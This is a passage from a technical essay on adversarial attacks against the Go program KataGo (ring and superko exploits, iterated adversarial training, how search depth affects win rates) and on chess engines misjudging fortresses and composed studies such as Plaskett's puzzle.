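Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the May 2023 network. The adversary moved the ring from the corner to the middle of one side and started winning again. It won 188 of 400 games (47%) when KataGo used 4,096 visits, and 7 of 40 (17.5%) when KataGo used 100,000. Because the second figure comes from only 40 games, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 33%.

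Tseng and colleagues repeated the exercise on networks from December 2023 and May 2024. These had received about 3.3 and 4.7 times as much of the new training as the May 2023 network. Both use an 18-block design that KataGo introduced in March 2023 and play above the best human level with only 64 visits per move.

Tseng and colleagues trained a new adversary against the December 2023 network. They call it the continuous adversary because they kept updating its opponent to the latest KataGo network. It won 65% of games at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536. Unlike the original adversary, it built nearly the same shape inside the ring every time. They suspect it had to settle on a narrow strategy because Wu's training had left fewer ways to win.

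In February 2024 Wu added positions from the continuous adversary to KataGo's training. By May the adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits had dropped from 65% to 3%. The researchers then trained another adversary against the May 2024 network and named it the big adversary, after its large, oblong rings. It won 75% of games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536, and its win rate was still rising when training stopped.

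The adversaries' win rates at 4,096 visits are, in order, 47%, 65% and 75%. This increase probably doesn't mean that KataGo was getting worse, because each figure comes from a different adversary. The big adversary also beat the December 2023 network more often than the continuous one did at 65,536 visits (35% to 27%), so it may simply have found a better attack.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

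Wu prioritizes ordinary playing strength, so ring positions make up very little of KataGo's training. Tseng and colleagues tried a larger share. Starting from the 2022 network, they ran nine rounds of training. In each round, they trained the network against the current adversary, then froze the network and trained the adversary to beat it. The network played 18% of its training games against the adversary and the rest against itself.

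Each retrained network usually beat the adversary it had trained against and all earlier adversaries when it had at least 16 visits, but it often lost with four. In the ninth round, the network won 74% of its games against that round's adversary at 8 visits and about 97% at 300.

For rings of a familiar kind, a small search corrects the errors that remain after training. This is plausibly because the network now judges most of these positions correctly, so its remaining errors are more scattered and easier for search to remove.

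To test the ninth network against an adversary it hadn't trained against, the researchers trained one more, the final iterated adversary. The network used at most 512 visits during this training. The adversary won 59% of games when the network used 4,096 visits and 42% when it used 65,536. Training the adversary took about a quarter of the computation used to train the network.

All the adversaries from the nine rounds attack rings, but the group inside the ring varies. One adversary built a very large inner group, others built inner groups with one or more ko fights, and the final one used a small diamond of four stones. A person would answer all of these the same way, by capturing the inner group before the ring runs out of liberties. The networks' defense apparently doesn't generalize from one kind of ring to the next. The final adversary won 36% of its games at 4,096 visits against KataGo's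 December 2023 network, which it had never played in training, so that network shares at least part of the weakness with the one the adversary trained against.

Defending against a known attack took relatively little computation. Over the nine rounds, training the adversaries took about 18 times as much computation as training the networks. The ninth network was somewhat weaker in ordinary play, about 107 Elo points below the 2022 network at 4,096 visits, but still far stronger than any human.

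### What each doubling of search gains

The researchers tested these adversaries over different ranges of search, so it helps to compare the results using odds, meaning the adversary's wins divided by its losses. The continuous adversary won 65% of its games at 4,096 visits, or 1.86 wins per loss, and 27% at 65,536 visits, or 0.37 wins per loss. Its odds fell by a factor of five over four doublings of visits, or about 1.5 per doubling.

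The comparison also includes the atari and stalling adversaries, which build rings against the ninth-round network, and the gift adversary, which beats KataGo's December 2023 network without a ring. The last row is for a vision transformer, a differently designed network that Tseng and colleagues trained from scratch.

| Adversary | Network attacked | Adversary's wins, smaller search | Adversary's wins, larger search | Odds divided by, per doubling |
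|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | KataGo 2022 | 97% at 4,096 | 72% at 10,000,000 | 1.3 |
| Original, trained further | KataGo May 2023 | 47% at 4,096 | 17.5% at 100,000 | 1.4 |
| Continuous | KataGo December 2023 | 65% at 4,096 | 27% at 65,536 | 1.5 |
| Big | KataGo May 2024 | 75% at 4,096 | 56% at 65,536 | 1.2 |
| Final iterated | Ninth-round network | 59% at 4,096 | 42% at 65,536 | 1.2 |
| Atari | Ninth-round network | 81% at 512 | 4% at 4,096 | 4.7 |
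| Stalling | Ninth-round network | 91% at 512 | 5% at 4,096 | 5.8 |
| Gift | KataGo December 2023 | 91% at 512 | falls sharply above 1,024 | |
| Vision transformer's own | Vision transformer | | 78% at 65,536 | |

Each doubling of search divides the first five adversaries' odds of winning by 1.2 to 1.5. The figure for the 2022 network, which had no special training, is within that range at 1.3. The figure of 1.4 for May 2023 could be from about 1.1 to 1.7, because few games were played at 100,000 visits. Retraining lowered the adversaries' win rates at 4,096 visits, but there is no clear sign that it made further search more effective against the attacks that still worked.

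If the trend continued, KataGo's May 2024 network would need about two billion visits per move to cut the big adversary's win rate to 5%. This projection is uncertain because it rests on only two measurements, and the win rate could fall faster once the search is deep enough to regularly cover the whole capture.

Tseng and colleagues define inference-compute robustness as the rate at which a program's win rate against a given adversary rises as the program uses more computation per move. A program's overall robustness is its slowest such rate against any adversary under consideration. The researchers also had each network play a copy of itself with a fixed search budget. They count a network as lacking this robustness if its win rate rises much more slowly against an adversary than against the copy.

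None of the defended networks did well on this test against the strongest adversaries. The adversary's win rate stayed above the copy's, so the network needed more search to beat the adversary than to beat itself. This is remarkable because the original adversary, from which most of these descend, loses to novices. However, the adversary's higher win rate doesn't strictly show that its win rate fell more slowly as search increased. The networks gained quickly from extra search against the atari and gift adversaries.

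Those two adversaries and the stalling adversary searched with 600 visits to their opponents' 512, so Tseng and colleagues reduced the adversaries' search to test whether their wins depended on this advantage. With 64 visits, the adversaries still won between 55% and 91% of their games against opponents using 512, and without any search they won 13% to 29%.

### A ring that dies in one move

The atari adversary is named for leaving many of its own stones in atari, where the opponent could capture them on the next move. It also relies on the bamboo joint, a shape in which two pairs of stones face each other across two empty points. If the opponent plays on one of the points, the owner can connect the pairs by playing on the other, so the joint is ordinarily a very safe connection.

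*Iterated adversarial training*, another page on the project's website, describes a game against the ninth-round network at 512 visits. The network's first joints appeared at moves 24, 28 and 52, and by move 102 it had a large ring. The adversary spent over a hundred moves closing in from outside, then threatened to split a joint at move 217. The network connected at moves 218 and 220, each time using up one of the ring's liberties. Capturing one of the many loose stones at move 222 would have saved the ring, but the network connected again, and the adversary captured the entire ring at move 223.

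Here the refutation comes one ply after the mistake, which probably explains why a larger search finds it. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that the network gives the capturing move a prior of 0.001 and nearly all visits go to the losing connection. The search would then try the capture about once in a thousand visits, so it would probably miss it with 512 visits and reach it about four times with 4,096. Even one visit could be enough, because the capture removes the ring from the board and the network no longer has to evaluate it. A prior that low would produce a sudden change like the adversary's fall from 81% to 4%.

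The stalling adversary, which passes on its first few turns, is harder to explain this way. In the game on the same page, the network could still save its ring at move 232, and the adversary didn't capture it until move 341. The adversary may have been able to capture much sooner, since it can delay capturing a ring that the network can no longer save. Wang and colleagues measured how long captures take for the original adversary, but nobody seems to have done the same for each of the others.

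No one can yet predict which adversaries will keep winning against deeper search. All of them trained against search budgets of about a thousand visits at most. Tseng and colleagues point out that the gift and atari adversaries started from an early version of the original adversary, which beat KataGo only when KataGo didn't search, while the continuous and final iterated adversaries started from later versions that could already beat KataGo with large search budgets. The starting version doesn't explain every result, because the stalling adversary also started from a later version and still failed at 4,096 visits.

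The attacks' failures at high visit counts also don't prove that the ninth-round network is safe at those counts. The original adversary learned to beat large searches only late in its training, and the final iterated adversary shows that at least one strategy for doing so works against this network.

### The gift attack

The gift adversary needs no ring. It exploits positional superko, a broader version of the ko rule that forbids any move recreating an earlier board position. The attack takes four plies:

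1. One KataGo stone stands next to a group of the adversary's that is as good as dead. KataGo adds a second stone beside it, for no benefit, and the adversary can now capture both.
2. The adversary captures the two stones with a single move.
3. KataGo would normally take back the stone that made the capture. But this would leave the board exactly as it was before KataGo's gift, so the superko rule forbids it, and KataGo has to play elsewhere.
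4. The adversary uses its next turn to complete a second eye, and its dead group comes to life.

*Positional adversarial training* describes one of these games. KataGo's estimate of its winning chances reached 98% by move 24. KataGo first offered two stones at move 206, when doing so was still harmless, and repeated the offer several times. At move 344 the same gift revived a whole group. KataGo still seemed to be ahead, but it repeated the mistake on the other side of the board at move 366 and lost by 10.5 points.

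KataGo would gain nothing by offering the stones even without the superko rule. The network also has the information it needs, because one of its inputs marks moves that superko forbids. Wu found that older KataGo networks misjudge these positions too, although the adversary wins only against recent ones. After he added examples to the training in February 2024, the adversary's win rate at 512 visits dropped from 91% to zero in 200 games.

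Pelrine learned this attack from game records too. He beat the December 2023 network when it played without search, but failed in several attempts when it used 256 and 512 visits. He still set up the shapes easily in those games, but KataGo no longer made the gift.

Tseng and colleagues suggest that the attack works only if KataGo rates the gift highly enough to play it but doesn't search the area thoroughly enough to find the reply. If there are valuable moves elsewhere, KataGo plays those instead. Otherwise, its search predicts that the adversary will respond locally, and soon finds that the group comes to life. The more visits KataGo has, the harder it is for the adversary to avoid both outcomes.

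A ring attack has no such conflict, because the attacker benefits when KataGo searches less around the ring. The attacker can also make the capture take longer, so that KataGo has to look further ahead to save itself. Pelrine did this when he copied the big adversary's method, building a large ring and giving his own surrounding groups plenty of liberties. He beat the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits on his third attempt.

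Copying the continuous adversary was much harder and took him more than 20 attempts against KataGo at 512 visits. He finally won with a move that filled a liberty of the ring and also threatened to cut off a tail of KataGo's stones, which gave the move an obvious purpose apart from the ring. KataGo let him take the tail, still had a large lead, and then missed its last chance to save the ring. It made the same mistake when the researchers gave it 4,096 visits at the critical move.

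### Whether these are horizon problems

When the results came out in 2024, the writer Gwern suggested that the gift and atari attacks looked like a horizon problem, in which the adversary postpones the collapse until it is too many moves away for the network to detect. The network may then give the refuting line such low values that the search needs an enormous number of visits to find it.

Wu disagreed about the gift attack. He described it as a plain blind spot two or three moves deep, in both the value and the policy prior, and said search therefore fixes it more easily than it fixes rings. The network's raw outputs didn't change when he switched to a different superko rule. His best guess was that the network had overgeneralised from ordinary games, where the same shape occurs fairly often but the moves usually come in a different order and the gift does no harm.

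The quick drop in the gift adversary's win rate supports Wu. Gwern's description fits the stronger ring attacks better, because the attacker can delay the capture in those attacks. But distance alone isn't the cause, since the network also has to misjudge the ring.

Wu also regarded the atari attack as another ring attack, and he cautioned against drawing much from which variant a particular adversary finds. Rings can differ in size, in whether they have an eye, in the state of the group inside, and in how many liberties each neighbouring group has, so the number of combinations is huge. Ordinary fights between groups vary just as much, but self-play produces plenty of those. Once an adversary finds one or two weaknesses among the rings, it gains nothing from finding others. On this account, each round of retraining fixes the weakness that the last adversary exploited and leaves most of the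 others, which roughly matches the results of the nine rounds.

### A vision transformer on 19×19 and 11×11 boards

Wu had earlier attributed the weakness to the need for a convolutional network to pass liberty counts from stone to stone. A vision transformer avoids that restriction. Tseng and colleagues built one that divides the board into patches of two by two points, and in each of its 16 layers every patch can draw directly on information from every other. They trained it by self-play with KataGo's method.

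The network needs a lot of search to surpass the best humans. The researchers estimate that its rating is just below the highest a human has ever had at 32,768 visits and above it at 65,536. *Vision transformer* reports that the network won two of three games against professionals and lost the other after mishandling the Flying Dagger opening. KataGo had the same weakness until it trained on specially added positions. The new network trained without those positions, and tens of thousands of visits didn't correct the weakness.

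The original adversary won 2.5% of its games against the transformer at 512 visits. After further training, it won 78% at 65,536 visits. That win rate isn't comparable with the others at the same visit count, because the transformer needs roughly a thousand times as many visits as KataGo's December 2023 network to play above human level. Pelrine also beat the transformer at 65,536 visits and found it the easiest of his targets for a ring attack.

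A small convolutional network, trained similarly for comparison, was vulnerable to the same adversary. The weakness appeared early in both networks, and they lost more often to the original adversary as they became stronger at ordinary Go. The convolutional network became vulnerable at a lower playing strength, so transformers may be slightly more resistant.

The transformer was also vulnerable on smaller boards, where distances are shorter, which is evidence against the objection that it fails because 16 layers are too few to analyse a ring that spans much of the board. Its adversary was still effective on 13×13 boards, and the network also misjudged an 11×11 ring position that the researchers constructed. Black is winning in that position, but over ten searches of 512 visits each, the program gave White an average winning chance of 79.9%. When the researchers swapped one stone to break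 the ring, White's estimated chance fell to 1.7%, which is about right.

They then gave the original ring position four times as much search. At 2,048 visits, White's estimated chance of winning fell to 6.5%, which corrected nearly all of a very large error. This is one of the few cases where someone recorded the value itself at two search budgets. However, it is only one hand-made position, and captures on an 11×11 board probably take fewer moves than those in the 19×19 games.

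### Mixing convolutions and transformers

*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* reports a better result for ResTNet, a hybrid network that alternates convolutional and transformer blocks. The convolutional blocks are meant to handle local fights, and the transformer blocks are meant to connect distant parts of the board. The researchers compared a ten-block hybrid with a ten-block convolutional network. To save computation, they trained both on a million games between strong human players instead of by self-play.

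The test used 24 openings from games in which the original adversary had drawn KataGo into building a ring. Each network played 720 games against the adversary, 30 from each opening. The convolutional network lost 70% of its games and the hybrid lost 24%. Since both networks faced the same positions, this is good evidence that network design can make a difference.

The hybrid still evaluated rings poorly. Both networks also learned to predict who would own each point at the end of the game, on a scale from −1 for White to 1 for Black. In the ring positions, the mean squared error was 2.58 for the convolutional network and 1.07 for the hybrid. A completely confident wrong prediction has a squared error of 4, and a prediction of 0, which favours neither player, has an error of 1. The convolutional network was therefore confidently wrong about many points, and the hybrid's average error was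 about the same as if it had predicted 0 for every point.

This result is limited evidence about defence, because the adversary had trained against KataGo and had no chance to adapt to the hybrid. KataGo's May 2023 network also passed this kind of test, before the adversary trained further and won 47% of their games. The paper also gives only one loss rate for each network, so it can't show whether the hybrid gains more from additional search.

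After ruling out convolutions, Tseng and colleagues named self-play training as a likely cause of the vulnerability, since a program that only plays copies of itself may never explore rings. But the convolutional network learned from human games and still lost most of its games. Some of those losses may reflect weak play in general, because the network was small and started with the ring already on the board. Even so, a shortage of rings in the training games seems a better explanation than self-play as such, because large rings are presumably rare in human games too.

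### KataGo's networks in 2025 and 2026

Since these tests, KataGo has released larger networks with 28 blocks, starting in May 2024. Tseng and colleagues didn't attack these networks because they would have had to rework their software. KataGo's release notes from May 2026 describe the public training run as still improving.

By August 2026 the project had also released a transformer-based network. *Transformers are here*, an announcement to customers of the Go analysis company AI Sensei, says the new network gives much stronger analysis with the same number of playouts and misreads complicated fights less often. The claim is about ordinary games, and the announcement doesn't mention rings.

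Nobody appears to have published a test of ring attacks on the 28-block or transformer networks, or a new kind of attack on KataGo since 2024. The known adversaries would probably do badly against these networks if Wu's training positions are still in use, but a newly trained adversary might not. Each time researchers trained a new ring adversary against a KataGo network in 2023 and 2024, it won at least 47% of its games at 4,096 visits. The vision transformer's losses give little reason to expect that changing the design alone would prevent such wins.

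## Chess fortresses

When a search in Go reaches the capture of a ring of stones, the stones leave the board and the network no longer has to evaluate them. In a chess fortress, the search may never reach such a resolution, because the stronger side can't break through but can keep moving its pieces without losing its extra material.

A well-known study (a composed position with a set solution) shows this clearly. White has two bishops and eight pawns against two rooks, a bishop and eight pawns. Leela Chess Zero's *Achilles heel of Chess engines* (2018), a post on the project's blog, gives the line that draws:

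1.Ba4+ Kxa4 2.b3+ Kb5 3.c4+ Kc6 4.d5+ Kd7 5.e6+ Kxd8 6.f5

White has given away both bishops, and each white pawn now stands directly in front of a black one, so no pawn can advance. The white pawns guard every square where a black piece could get through, and Black's own pawns block the lines along which the rooks and bishop could attack, so White only has to move the king back and forth.

Black is 13 pawns ahead by the usual count, in which a rook is worth five pawns and a bishop three. Neither side can force a change in this balance, so Black is still 13 pawns ahead in the positions 10, 30 or 60 plies later. Minimax gives the root the score of one of these later positions, so an evaluator that relies on material makes the same error at every depth.

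### The fifty-move rule as a search horizon

To get the right score, the search has to reach a draw under the rules. Repetition is rare, because the stronger side can usually arrange its pieces in enough different ways to avoid it. The search therefore usually has to reach a draw by the fifty-move rule, which requires 100 plies without a capture or pawn move.

Seven of the eleven plies in the study's solution are captures or pawn moves, which restart the fifty-move count. The last of these is 6.f5, so the draw comes 100 plies later, at ply 111 from the starting position. If Black offered a piece and White took it, the count would start again. In other fortresses, the stronger side still has spare pawn moves. With five, each saved until the limit is close, it could delay the draw for about 600 plies.

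Even if the search reaches the limit in one line, the root keeps the wrong score as long as Black can choose another line that stops short of it with the 13-pawn lead intact.

According to a guess in the Leela post, traditional programs would need to search 80 or more plies to solve fortresses. At the time, they easily reached 25. Stockfish now reports depths of 50 or 60 after a few minutes on a fast computer, still far short of 111 plies.

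### Right moves with wrong values

In March 2017 the mathematician Roger Penrose published a position meant to show a difference between human and computer thinking. White has a king and four pawns against a queen, two rooks, three bishops and five pawns. Pawns wall in Black's queen, rooks and king on one side of the board, leaving only the bishops free to move. All three move on dark squares, so they can never check a white king that stays on light ones.

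ChessBase's *A chess problem holds the key to human consciousness* reports that Fritz 13 put Black 31.72 pawns ahead in a drawn position. Houdini 5.01 searched 34 plies and put Black 24.91 ahead. Both programs had hand-written evaluators. Black's three bishops can stand on the 26 free dark squares in 2,600 ways, so Black can easily play fifty moves without repeating a position. A chess forum member reported in *Penrose Puzzle* that another program, Komodo, immediately evaluated the position as a draw once two of the bishops were removed. A single bishop has only 26 squares, so the search probably reached repetitions much sooner.

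The Penrose Institute said that programs consistently failed to find the right move. Friedel (2017) disagrees in *On human and computer intelligence in chess (with solution!)*, saying that programs defend the position perfectly while showing White as hopelessly lost. According to the forum thread, all four of White's king moves draw. White could go wrong by taking a rook with a pawn, which would let the queen out. A program avoids this mistake as long as it scores the captures lower than the king moves, even if all the scores are wrong.

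In the study that begins 1.Ba4+, the programs also rank the moves incorrectly. The solution increases Black's material lead from 7 pawns to 13, and a search that doesn't reach the fifty-move limit finds no compensation for White. According to Friedel, programs playing White choose another move and lose. The same kind of wrong value that didn't affect the result in Penrose's position therefore turns a draw into a loss here.

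### A score that stops rising

A program on the stronger side can also err by allowing a fortress in a winning position. The Spectator's *Man and machine* (2025), a chess column, describes a 1970 game in which Laszlo Hazai moved his queen where Arshak Petrosian's knight could take it. Petrosian took it, Hazai closed the position with a few pawn moves, and the game was drawn even though Petrosian had a queen against a bishop.

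Guid and Bratko (2012), in *Detecting Fortresses in Chess*, write that the best programs of the time all took the queen as well. The chess trainer Mark Dvoretsky, author of a standard endgame manual, had shown that White could win by leaving the queen alone and bringing the king and knight round to attack a pawn. Once the fortress was complete, the program Rybka still reported an advantage of 6.74 to 6.80 pawns at every depth from 2 to 20 plies.

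Guid and Bratko proposed detecting fortresses by the score's lack of change as the search deepens. In a won position, the score should rise because a deeper search should get closer to the win. In a fortress, the score levels off and several moves tend to get almost the same score, because no move makes progress.

In one test, Rybka and Houdini 1.5a, which both had hand-written evaluators, searched twelve positions that Dvoretsky's manual describes as fortresses, at depths from 2 to 20 plies. In every position, both programs' scores stayed practically the same from some depth on, apart from slight fluctuations in Houdini's. Deeper search did not correct the scores, but comparing them across depths showed that something was wrong.

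Since every test position was a fortress, the experiment doesn't show how often won positions also produce flat scores. Guid and Bratko give an example. White appears unable to get through, and Rybka's scores for its top-ranked moves stay flat up to 20 plies, but White can win by sacrificing two of the last three pawns, starting with g4. With its normal settings, Rybka didn't select g4 even at 30 plies.

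When Guid and Bratko made Rybka calculate an exact score for every legal move, g4 scored highest from 17 plies on. Its score had been rising since the shallowest searches, while it was still below the scores of the other moves. Guid and Bratko therefore recommend examining every legal move when the score is flat, then searching deeper on any move whose score is rising. In this position, examining every move to 12 plies took less than ten seconds. A program that declared a draw whenever the score was flat would miss the win.

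An older version of Rybka, the top-rated program of 2006, sometimes failed to win the easy endgame of king and rook against king. When it searched four or more plies, it gave every winning position the same score, 4.92, unless the search found a mate. With a ten-ply search, it failed to win 19 of 100 simulated games that started from positions with mate in 16 moves. With a two-ply search, its scores rose as mate got closer, and it won every game from randomly chosen positions. The deeper search correctly scored the positions as winning, but its scores didn't indicate which moves made progress.

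Miguel Illescas, a grandmaster who worked for the team behind IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, suggested nearly the same test in 2017. In a message that Friedel published, Illescas said that there is no win if several of the best moves have exactly the same stable evaluation. Readers replied with a 1981 position by Paul Lamford in which White seems completely shut in but can win. One reader outlined a plan in which White rearranges the rooks and king before sacrificing the queen.

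Illescas had made this kind of mistake himself in a 2006 study, in which White was supposed to draw by building a fortress. He later found that a black rook could get in, and he changed the position. Another reader argued that a program makes the smaller error by treating every apparent fortress as a win, because false fortresses are probably much more common than real ones, but nobody appears to have counted either kind.

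### Stockfish against Leela, April 2025

Stockfish and Leela reached a fortress in game 15 of a match in the Classical Cup 4, a computer event on Chess.com. By then both programs relied entirely on learned evaluators. Stockfish, playing White, had a strong attack and a rook for a bishop and a pawn. According to The Spectator, Stockfish evaluated the position after 47.Nf5 as essentially a certain win.

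1. Leela gave up its queen for a knight with 47...Qxf5 48.exf5 and then played Bf6. White had a queen and two rooks against a rook, a bishop and a knight, but no square where the major pieces could get in.
2. Stockfish moved its pieces around for 34 moves without a capture or a pawn move.
3. It then tried the only break, 83.Rxe5 Rxe5 84.Rxe5 Bxe5, and advanced a pawn to f7. Leela's remaining pieces covered every square where the queen could enter.
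4. The game ended as a draw by adjudication after 132 moves.

The game also shows how far captures and pawn moves can push back the fifty-move limit. When Leela chose its 47th move, the limit was 102 plies away, assuming neither side captured or moved a pawn after 48.exf5. White's rook sacrifice and pawn moves extended this to 180 plies, and the game ended nine plies before the limit.

In the forum thread *Nice queen sacrifice from Lc0*, started by Uski, members ran several programs on the position after 47.Nf5. They used different computers and settings, and Leela's scale differs from Stockfish's, so the figures in the table are best compared within one program. Positive values favour White. The figures don't show what Stockfish calculated during the match.

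| Program | Reported depth | Positions searched | Black's move | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 16.1 | 32 | 307 million | Kh8 | 3.51 |
| Stockfish 16.1 | 36 | 1.8 billion | Kf8 | 4.05 |
| Stockfish 16.1 | 37 | 2.3 billion | Qxf5 | 2.64 |
| Stockfish 16.1 | 45 | 6.2 billion | Qxf5 | 2.14 |
| Crystal | 18 | 125 million | Qxf5 | 0.76 |
| Crystal | 37 | 113 billion | Qxf5 | 0.11 |
| Leela 0.31.2 | 2 | 5 | Qxf5 | 1.18 |
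| Leela 0.31.2 | 9 | 19,000 | Qxf5 | 0.88 |
| Leela 0.31.2 | 16 | 12 million | Qxf5 | 1.02 |

Stockfish 16.1 searched more than two billion positions, which took about four minutes on twelve processor cores, before it found the queen sacrifice. Its evaluation then fell only to 2.14, which still means White will probably win, since 1.0 corresponds to a 50% chance of a White win. The extra search corrected the move but removed less than half of the error in the evaluation.

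Leela preferred the sacrifice after searching five positions. Its evaluation then improved slightly, but after another ten minutes of search it was worse than at 19,000 positions. Leela's advantage here evidently came from its network. Only Crystal, a version of Stockfish that *Diversifying AI* (2023) describes as built for chess puzzles, reached an evaluation close to zero. In another run it reached exactly zero, but the person testing it suspected it still had results from an earlier search in memory.

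Before it found the sacrifice, Stockfish 16.1 raised its estimate of White's advantage from 3.51 to 4.05 as it searched deeper. A forum member ran Promenade, another program based on Stockfish, on the position one ply earlier. Its evaluation rose from 2.60 at depth 23 to 4.24 at depth 43 because it never found the queen sacrifice. Guid and Bratko's test would not have flagged either case. It can detect a fortress that is already on the board, but the score may keep rising while the search misses the move that creates one.

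Another member played through the first 80 moves and analysed the resulting position with Stockfish 17.1, which gave White an advantage of 1.03 at depth 52. The fifty-move limit was only 35 plies away. In Stockfish's main line, White restarts the count at move 97, two plies before the limit, by giving up a rook for a pawn. This is the horizon effect again, since the sacrifice postpones the draw beyond the end of the search.

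The member then stepped back through the game to the position after 47.Nf5, so that Stockfish could reuse what it had stored about the later positions. Stockfish still evaluated the position at 1.99 after searching 8.9 billion positions to depth 60. No tablebase covers a position with so many pieces, so the claim that it is a draw rests on human analysis and on Stockfish's failure to break through.

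### Why developers have tolerated the error

Stockfish's developers test proposed changes in thousands of games against the current version. Stockfish's *Creating my first test* says that a change must bring a big benefit if it adds a lot of complexity. That standard is hard for a fortress detector to meet, because fortresses are rare but the detector would use computing time in every position. One of Friedel's readers guessed that a detector would use 1% to 5% of the program's resources and help in 0.001% of positions.

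Checking for fortresses can weaken a program's play, depending on where in the search it checks. A participant in *Penrose Puzzle* points out that a program can run any analysis of the root position without losing strength, but that recognising fortresses at the leaves is a different task. In Hazai's game, checking only the root would have been too late for White, because the program has to recognise the fortress before it takes the queen.

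Some changes that needed less computation did pass the tests. For several years after 2020, Stockfish used its network in most positions but kept the faster hand-written function for positions with a large material imbalance, where fortresses often arise. Next Chess Move's *Use NNUE more for fortresses* records a change that made Stockfish use the network more as the number of moves without a capture or pawn move grew. In 29,768 games at the longer of two time limits, the changed version won 1,747 and lost 1,590, a gain of about 2 Elo.

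Next Chess Move's *Detect fortresses a little bit quicker* describes a later change that sped up this switch because the hand-written function was "just bad" in some fortresses. SFisGOD (2020), in *Dev Builds » 20200808-0633*, restored a search rule that looks further ahead after certain late captures and pawn moves to help keep fortresses. The developers had removed the rule when Stockfish had only the hand-written function, but it became useful again with the network. The new version won 1,013 games and lost 891 out of 14,416, a gain of about 3 Elo. Work on fortresses may therefore bring a measurable gain, but these tests used whole games and can't show how much of the gain came from fortresses.

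A common reply to the developers is that programs evaluate positions piecemeal, adding up many small advantages and leaving the rest to search. A person can see that the pawns are locked and that an extra rook therefore doesn't help. On this view, separate rules for particular fortresses would leave the underlying weakness in place.

The argument fits hand-written evaluators well, since they add up separate terms, but it is less convincing as a claim about all programs. One of Friedel's readers tried the corrected Illescas study on Chiron 2, which predates Stockfish's adoption of a network. Chiron found the first move and evaluated the position as 0.00 at depth 6, after searching about a thousand positions. Another reader's copy of Stockfish put Black 3.5 pawns ahead. Chiron presumably had some built-in knowledge of blocked positions, which helped it more than a much deeper search would have.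 Leela's much lower estimate of White's advantage in the April 2025 game suggests that a network can learn some of this knowledge too.

### Newer versions of both programs

Leela wasn't always better at this. According to the project's 2018 post, it was as bad at fortresses as traditional programs and perhaps shuffled its pieces even more in blocked positions. The post expressed hope that more training would help, since a network can learn from the games it trains on.

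*Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes a game in which Leela, using a transformer network with 190 million parameters, built a fortress in a lost position against Stockfish and drew. Stockfish evaluated itself as 7 pawns ahead after searching 11 billion positions. For over 100 moves its evaluation stayed above 3, which the paper equates with a winning chance of more than 99%. However, the researchers who trained the network chose this game to illustrate its strengths, so it doesn't show how often Leela recognises a fortress. *Chessformer* (2026) reports that a later transformer made Leela more than 100 Elo stronger than a convolutional network of similar size, but that figure measures average strength rather than fortress recognition.

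Stockfish's developers say version 18 evaluates fortresses "significantly better" than earlier versions and credit changes to the search. But they also trained its network on more than 100 billion positions scored by Leela, so some of the improvement may come from the evaluator. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of recent versions of Stockfish and Leela on a fixed set of fortresses.

Suitable positions may already exist. *Diversifying AI*, which tests varied AlphaZero players on positions like Penrose's, mentions a collection that the grandmaster Hedinn Steingrimsson made by adding or removing pieces in known fortresses. If some of those changes make a fortress breakable, researchers could use the collection to measure false alarms as well as missed fortresses.

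## Chess studies composed to mislead engines

Composers of chess studies often build solutions around moves that lose material or seem to do nothing, which a program's evaluator normally rates poorly. The simplest remedy is to search longer. A program could also search more broadly, spending more time on moves that look bad, or combine several differently trained evaluators, which may not all make the same mistake.

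### The moves that look wrong in Plaskett's puzzle

The Dutch composer Gijs van Breukelen created Plaskett's puzzle in the 1970s. The English grandmaster James Plaskett showed it to players at a 1987 tournament in Brussels. Friedel (2018), in *Solution to a truly remarkable study*, recalls that nobody in the press room could solve it until Mikhail Tal, a former world champion, worked out the main idea on a walk.

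White has a king on d6, a knight on g4, a bishop on d1 and pawns on d7 and g3. Black has a king on h7, knights on a6 and g5, a bishop on b4 and pawns on c3, c5, e3 and h6. White is to move and wants to promote the d-pawn, but 1.d8=Q loses the queen to Nf7+, which attacks the king and queen together. The solution runs as follows:

1. White checks twice with the knight: 1.Nf6+ Kg7 2.Nh5+ Kg6.
2. White gives the knight away with 3.Bc2+ Kxh5.
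3. White promotes, although the fork is still there: 4.d8=Q Nf7+ 5.Ke6 Nxd8+ 6.Kf5. White now has only a bishop and a pawn against a bishop, two knights and four pawns, but Black's king has no safe square.
4. White makes five bishop moves in a row without giving check, each with a new threat of mate. Black promotes two pawns to knights to hold on, and White mates on move 14.

Black can avoid this mate with 4...Kg4, though White still wins. In the corrected version that Maharaj and colleagues used for most of their tests, Black's knight starts on h8 instead of g5, and White can force mate in 29 plies.

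### Stockfish 14 and Leela on the same position

In the original puzzle, Stockfish 14 at depth 30 ranked 1.Nxe3 first, left 1.Nf6+ out of its top five moves, and put Black 3.62 ahead. At depth 39 it corrected both the move and the evaluation, choosing 1.Nf6+ and putting White 5.44 ahead. The 2021 preprint by Maharaj and colleagues reports that these searches took 77 seconds and 18 minutes on an ordinary processor. In the corrected puzzle, Stockfish found the forced mate at about depth 40, after searching nearly 1.9 billion positions.

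Leela still hadn't solved the corrected puzzle after 60 million positions. The table shows how it divided its search:

| First move | Policy prior | Estimated winning chance | Share of visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nxe3 | 15.75% | 3.01% | 92.35% |
| d8=Q | 13.33% | 5.02% | 1.27% |
| Bc2+ | 9.22% | 4.20% | 1.07% |
| Nf6+ (wins) | 7.40% | 4.86% | 0.36% |
| Kc6 | 7.23% | 5.44% | 2.39% |
| d8=R | 3.11% | 5.86% | 0.53% |

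Leela gave most of its visits to 1.Nxe3, the move with the lowest value in the table. Maharaj and colleagues attribute this partly to an extra output of its network, which predicts how many more moves the game will last. When every move appears to lose, Leela's search favors the one that prolongs the game, and the network predicted that the game would last 96 more moves after 1.Nxe3.

A low prior on the first move wasn't the main obstacle to finding the mate. Leela gave 1.Nf6+ about 216,000 visits, but would have given it more than four million if it had spread its visits in proportion to the priors. When the researchers played 1.Nf6+ for it, Leela found the mate after about 5.5 million positions, roughly 25 times the number of visits the move had received.

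If 1.Nf6+ had kept its 0.36% share, Leela would have needed about 1.5 billion positions in total. But when a move's apparent deficit stays constant, the selection rule makes its visits grow only with the square root of the total. If the deficit had stayed constant here, Leela would have needed about 39 billion positions.

### Why alpha-beta found the sacrifice

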